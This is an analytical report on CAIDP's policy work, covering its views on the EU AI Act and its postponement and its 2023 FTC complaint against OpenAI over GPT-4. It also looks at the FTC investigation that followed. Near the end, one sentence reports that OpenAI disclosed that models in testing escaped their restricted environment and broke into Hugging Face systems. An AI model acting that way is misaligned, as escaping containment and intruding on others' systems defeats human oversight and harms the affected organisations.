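CAIDP still praised the Act publicly. In CAIDP's *Council of the European Union Approves EU AI Act*, Karine Caunes, who had edited the 2023 edition and now directed CAIDP Europe, called the Act "a historic achievement" and said that it now had to fulfil its purpose. Other campaigners were harsher. The day before the edition appeared, a joint civil society statement published by AlgorithmWatch (2024) criticised the Act's "many missed opportunities" to protect rights. ARTICLE 19 regretted the lack of complete bans on some of the most harmful uses of biometric technology. CAIDP had also wanted tougher biometric rules, so it differed from these critics mainly in emphasis.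 It had pressed negotiators to finish in the first half of 2023, arguing that without a law companies and governments would deploy AI without safeguards, a concern that even an imperfect law addressed.

### Whether the Act raised member states' scores

The Act probably did little for member states' scores in the 2023 edition. It imposed no duties in 2023, and no metric gives a point just for having an AI law. If the 2020 rules still applied, EU countries already had an automatic Yes for algorithmic transparency, so the Act could not raise that score. Nor could it yet affect their scores for national oversight, since member states were still working to name their supervisory authorities in May 2025, according to Yoder and Randolph.

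The rankings also support this. Slovenia and the Netherlands joined the leading group in the 2023 edition, but the Act can't explain why these two rose and other member states did not, because it covers all 27. A researcher might still have given credit for the Act under a looser metric, such as the one on fundamental rights in national AI policy. By 2026 Rotenberg was listing implementation of the Act among the strengths of the Netherlands, which was in Tier I, while France and Germany were in Tier II under the same law.

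### From adoption to enforcement

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans applied from 2 February 2025. CAIDP Europe sought a broad reading of the bans in comments to the EU AI Office, the Commission body that helps enforce the Act. CAIDP asked for guidelines that explicitly covered private companies and treated "dark patterns" (designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make) as manipulative or deceptive techniques.

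For generative AI, much depended on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act. CAIDP took part in three of the working groups that drafted it. On the first draft, CAIDP recommended a risk assessment before the release of every general-purpose model and accredited evaluators without conflicts of interest. On the second, it complained that phrases like "are encouraged" appeared 30 times. Its sharpest comments were on the third draft, which it said made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and privacy violations, and required providers to disclose little more than contact details. CAIDP had a strong position of its own, but its complaints concern wording that anyone can check, and each passage it criticised would have left companies more discretion.

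By spring 2025, implementation had become CAIDP's main concern. Yoder and Randolph saw near-global agreement on principles such as transparency and fairness, and named the pace of implementation and enforcement as the key challenge. They also reported that civil society groups feared the code would weaken the Act. The 2025 edition recommended implementing and enforcing existing frameworks such as the Act.

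The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, as planned, although under the original timetable the Commission could not fine their providers for another year. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The first of these would have applied six days later. The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

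Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, from a group of organisations and experts, objected that the Commission's proposal went far beyond the "technical changes" it was supposed to make. One proposed change, which appears in a March 2026 text of the European Parliament (2026), would replace companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI with a requirement that governments and the Commission encourage companies to do so. CAIDP had criticised the same kind of wording in the Code of Practice. The Omnibus did tighten the law in one respect, by banning "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people.

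The edition's enthusiasm for the Act has therefore proved more justified for generative AI than for the rest of the law. The rules for AI models took effect on time. The main protections for people whom an AI system screens for a job or a loan will not apply until more than three and a half years after CAIDP called the Act finalised. CAIDP had already named hiring assessments as a controversial use of AI in the report covering 2022, before generative AI dominated the news.

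CAIDP Europe had expected trouble during implementation, and in *Strategic Priority 1* it promised to monitor any removal of systems from the high-risk list and to stop large technology companies from using technical standards to rewrite the rules. Standards did become a problem, but partly because they were late, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the postponement. In his May 2026 slides, Rotenberg still called the Act the "global benchmark" and asked how effectively the EU would enforce it against major technology companies. The slides do not mention the postponement, which became law less than three months later.

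## The complaints about OpenAI to the US Federal Trade Commission

On 30 March 2023, CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its language model GPT-4. The complaint could not have relied on the 2023 edition of the index, which appeared on 4 April 2024. The edition covering 2022 also came out after the complaint, at least a week later.

CAIDP had announced its plan ten days earlier. In an open letter on its case page, CAIDP's *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg asked the FTC to "hit the pause button" so that laws and institutions could catch up. The day before CAIDP filed, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published its own open letter calling for a pause, which Rotenberg signed. CAIDP called that letter's demand "precisely the focus of this Complaint", but the institute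 asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while CAIDP wanted a regulator to halt one company's commercial product releases, with no fixed end date.

### The case against GPT-4

In its 46-page complaint, *In the matter of OpenAI, Inc* (2023), CAIDP calls GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". It sorts its evidence under eight headings: bias, children's safety, consumer protection, cybersecurity, deception, privacy, transparency and public safety.

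Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own system card, a document that describes the risks the company found in GPT-4 and its efforts to reduce them. CAIDP quotes these findings, among others:

- GPT-4 could reproduce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations for certain marginalized groups".
- It could make some steps of a cyberattack cheaper, and it was useful for drafting phishing emails.
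- It tended to make up facts, often more convincingly than earlier models.
- People could combine it with outside data to try to identify private individuals.
- Forecasters recruited by OpenAI predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce the risk of accelerating AI development.

CAIDP concludes that OpenAI released the model "with full knowledge of these risks". Citing the system card was shrewd, because OpenAI could hardly dispute its own findings. But the card is public, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI hid the risks. If regulators treat every published risk as an admission of guilt, companies will have a reason to publish less. CAIDP was already complaining that OpenAI had revealed too little about how it built GPT-4. One of the quoted warnings, about detailed guidance on illegal activities, applies only to the model "without safety mitigations".

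The rest of the evidence is uneven. The most concrete harm is a privacy failure in March 2023, when ChatGPT showed some users' chat histories to other people. Other passages concern older or different products; one cites a 2020 study of extremist text from GPT-3. Some are hypothetical, including questions from BEUC, a European consumer organisation, about what might happen if lenders used ChatGPT to score customers. CAIDP also discusses existential risk but concedes that the FTC has no legal authority over it.

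### The legal basis and the remedies

CAIDP's legal case rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a material claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. CAIDP sets out both tests but does not apply them step by step. It does not weigh GPT-4's harms against its benefits, which the unfairness test requires.

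CAIDP relies more heavily on the FTC's guidance to businesses. In 2020 the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau wrote that AI tools should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound". CAIDP argues that GPT-4 meets none of these requirements. The charge is strongest on transparency, because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, training data or training methods. However, *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, describes the guidance as non-binding, so ignoring it does not in itself violate Section 5.

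The FTC may also consider "established public policies" when it decides whether a practice is unfair. CAIDP argues that the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines for AI both qualify. The argument is plausible for the OECD principles, which the US government has endorsed, but weak for the Universal Guidelines, which come from civil society. A footnote in the complaint quotes the statutory rule that public policy may not be the primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

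CAIDP asked the FTC to open an investigation, find that the release of GPT-4 violated Section 5, and take these steps:

- halt further commercial deployment of GPT models
- require independent assessment before future releases and throughout a product's life
- require compliance with the FTC's AI guidance before further deployment
- create a public system for reporting incidents involving GPT-4
- start making rules with baseline standards for generative AI products

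The demand for independent assessment goes further than the norms CAIDP quotes in support. The Universal Guidelines call for an "adequate evaluation" before deployment, but the quoted passage does not require an outsider to do it. The FTC's guidance encouraged companies to consider independent audits but did not require them.

### From the complaint to the investigation

The FTC made no public response for more than three months. On 18 May, Christabel Randolph of CAIDP told the commissioners at an open meeting that her organisation had not even received an acknowledgement. On 10 July, CAIDP filed a supplement describing action against OpenAI by authorities in nine countries, including Italy, Canada and Japan. The supplement also covered newer concerns, such as risks to democracy, and cited the commissioners' own statements about protecting consumers from AI.

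Three days later, the Washington Post published a leaked copy of the FTC's demand to OpenAI for information. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* describes this kind of demand as a pre-litigation subpoena and the investigation as one that was supposed to be nonpublic. The letter was 20 pages long, according to Hamilton (2023) in *ChatGPT company probed over consumer protection issues*, and contained 49 questions and requests for 17 classes of documents.

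In August, CAIDP also complained to the FTC about the video-calling company Zoom, whose new terms of service had raised fears that it would train AI on customers' data. On 14 November, it submitted a 37-page second supplement on OpenAI, which covered enforcement abroad, new problems with ChatGPT and commitments that CAIDP said OpenAI had failed to uphold. Since the FTC was now investigating, CAIDP urged it to move the case forward and order safeguards. In a letter to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, CAIDP quoted President Biden's new executive order, which promised to enforce existing consumer protection law.

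### Whether the complaint prompted the investigation

CAIDP writes on its case page that the FTC's demand "closely traces the main issues and concerns" in CAIDP's complaint and first supplement. The table checks this claim against accounts of the demand by two law firms, Mintz and Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

| Subject | CAIDP's complaint | The FTC's demand, as the firms describe it |
|---|---|---|
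| Privacy and security | Exposed chat histories, use of personal data | The same March 2023 incident, personal data in training sets, plug-ins |
| Transparency | No disclosure of training data or methods | Sources, content and vetting of training data |
| Safety before release | No independent assessment | OpenAI's own safety checks before launch |
| False output | Misinformation in general | False or disparaging statements about real people |
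| Marketing | Misleading benchmark results | Advertising, claims about accuracy, research on what consumers understand |
| Bias | A main charge | No questions mentioned |
| Children's safety and cyberattacks | A separate heading for each | No questions mentioned |

The complaint and the FTC's questions overlap considerably, especially on privacy and training data. But CAIDP also lists bias among the subjects of the FTC's questions, and neither firm mentions it. The complaint also has no heading for damage to people's reputations, which interested the FTC. On deception, CAIDP concentrated on GPT-4's output to users, while the FTC asked at length about OpenAI's statements to customers.

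Some overlap was likely even if the complaint had no influence. Mintz points out that earlier FTC investigations had covered both of the demand's main subjects, data practices and harm to reputation. The FTC had been warning AI companies about unsupported claims since at least February 2023, and the March privacy failure was public knowledge. According to Rothwell Figg's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*, consumers had also filed several class actions against OpenAI in the month before the investigation became public.

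CAIDP's July supplement is unlikely to have prompted the FTC's investigation, although Rothwell Figg places the investigation "on the heels of" it. The supplement came three days before the leak, and the FTC probably could not have drafted and served 49 inquiries in that time. The March complaint is a more likely cause because the agency had much more time to act on it.

Showing that CAIDP's complaint led to the investigation would require the FTC's internal records: the date staff opened the matter, the memo recommending it, and some sign that they relied on CAIDP's filing. A distinctive phrase or mistake that appeared in both documents would also help. *FTC Investigation of OpenAI* (Wayne, 2025) is a freedom of information request for the investigative file, made in March 2025. It describes the investigation as one into anticompetitive practices, but the leaked demand was about consumer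 protection. For now, it is fair to conclude that CAIDP asked for an investigation and the FTC conducted one on similar subjects, perhaps partly because CAIDP had asked.

### Objections to the complaint

One objection is that the FTC lacks the power to do what CAIDP wanted. In a letter to Khan published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), Senator Ted Cruz cited the OpenAI demand as evidence that the agency intended to police AI without explicit authorisation from Congress. CAIDP answers that Section 5 already covers practices in almost every industry, whatever technology a company uses. It also points to settlements in 2021 and 2022 in which the FTC made companies delete algorithms or models built with improperly obtained data.

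CAIDP is right that the FTC has the power to investigate, and the settlements show that the agency can impose severe remedies. But those remedies followed specific violations involving particular data. Requiring independent approval before every future release would be closer to a licensing system, which Section 5 does not create. CAIDP's request for new rules was a better way to set general standards, though a much slower one.

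People also disagree about whether a chatbot's mistakes amount to deception. CAIDP argues that the FTC should treat them as deception, and cites DeepMind researchers who wrote that a false belief caused by a language model "may be best understood as 'deception'". However, the researchers were discussing the ethical and social risks of language models, while the FTC's legal test is whether a business practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. OpenAI had publicly warned that ChatGPT sometimes gives answers that sound plausible but are wrong.

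CAIDP replies that warnings are not enough, and quotes the FTC's statement that "merely warning your customers about misuse" will hardly deter bad actors. The FTC was referring to people who use AI tools to deceive others, so the statement supports CAIDP's points about fraud better than its argument about unintended errors. A case based on OpenAI's own claims would be stronger. If the company advertised more accuracy than it could prove, the FTC would not need to decide whether a chatbot can deceive anyone.

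The third dispute is about innovation. Hickok and Rotenberg wrote that they favoured growth and innovation but that society could not manage the risks of AI without keeping control of it. The complaint quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argued that regulation makes competition fairer for companies less willing to risk public safety. That is a good argument for rules that apply to every company but a weaker one for a halt that would have stopped only OpenAI.

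Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican FTC commissioner, dissented in 2024 from an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake product reviews. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) quotes his objection that banning a generative AI product because someone might use it for fraud "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers". His argument counts against CAIDP's arguments about phishing and disinformation, which depend on what other people do with GPT-4. It does little to weaken the privacy charge, since OpenAI was responsible for its own handling of users' data.

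### What became of the investigation

The 2023 investigation had produced no publicly reported charges, settlement or closure by late 2026. Jessica Rich, a former director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, says in Built In's *What the FTC Investigation Into OpenAI Means for the Future of AI* that investigations generally take a year or two and that the information gathered stays confidential. The lack of news therefore doesn't show that the FTC found nothing, but it has lasted well beyond the usual period. In October 2024, EPIC, another privacy group, was still asking the FTC to investigate OpenAI (*In re OpenAI*, 2024).

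The political climate then became less favorable to the case. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review every investigation begun under Biden. Mintz's *Does Trump’s AI Action Plan Handcuff the FTC and Antitrust Enforcement?* (2025) describes the aim as making sure that none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The instruction covers the OpenAI investigation if it was still open. By then Ferguson was the FTC's chair, and in December 2025 the agency set aside the Rytr order. Alston & Bird, a law firm, links the reversal to the administration's instructions on AI.

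The FTC began a separate inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and it became public in September. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry was already under way when OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform. The FTC sent both companies demands of more than 50 pages on 14 October. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reports that they cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. None of these accounts connects the inquiry to the 2023 investigation or to CAIDP.

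The new inquiry weakens one objection to the complaint, that the FTC has no authority to regulate AI. Ferguson had made that argument, but under his leadership the agency is using its consumer protection powers to investigate the safety of AI companies' products. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. CAIDP's complaint had headings for both deception and children's safety.

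The general halt that CAIDP requested never happened. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's decision in September 2026, made without a regulator's order, to halt the release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did poorly in safety tests.

### Scoring governments while campaigning before them

The complaint relies on two standards that the index used as metrics in 2020, the OECD principles and the Universal Guidelines, but not on the index's results. It mentions the index only once, in a footnote citing the 2020 edition as evidence of CAIDP's expertise. CAIDP's summaries of the two supplements do not mention the index.

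CAIDP promoted the Universal Guidelines, scored governments on whether they supported them, and then told a US agency that the guidelines were established public policy. This risks circularity, because a ranking can make a standard look more widely accepted than it is. The risk is much lower for the OECD principles, which governments adopted independently of CAIDP.

The overlap also affects how CAIDP writes about the United States. CAIDP wrote in the US chapter of the edition covering 2022 that the FTC had "failed to act on several pending complaints" about commercial AI. Its case page lists two earlier complaints by Rotenberg, including one from 2019 about the hiring software company HireVue, and these may be among the complaints CAIDP meant. The criticism may well be fair, but it came from an organisation with its own request before the agency. The 2023 edition covered the year in which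 the FTC opened the investigation CAIDP had asked for.

The complaint could have done only limited damage to the scores, because most metrics have nothing to do with the FTC. It could not affect whether the United States had endorsed the OECD principles or how Freedom House rated the country. Bias is most likely in the metric on independent oversight, where a researcher has to judge how well existing agencies work. A harsher mark there could matter if the country was near a tier boundary. Bias could also raise the mark, since a campaigning group has reason to present an agency that takes up its complaint as effective. The published reasons for the country's drop in 2026 do not mention the OpenAI case.

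Campaigning also benefits the index, because an organisation that has waited months for a regulator's reply knows things about American oversight that are not in official documents. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, whose reports CAIDP used for its human rights marks in 2020, also campaign against the governments they investigate. But they do not turn their findings into a total score, which can look more neutral than a report with a named author and an argument.

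CAIDP can reasonably both rate countries and file complaints if it keeps the two more separate. It could disclose its own complaints wherever the index discusses the agency concerned, publish the reason for each oversight score, and have people who had no part in the case score the United States. The last step would require a real change, because Rotenberg and Randolph both signed the complaint and have presented the index's findings.
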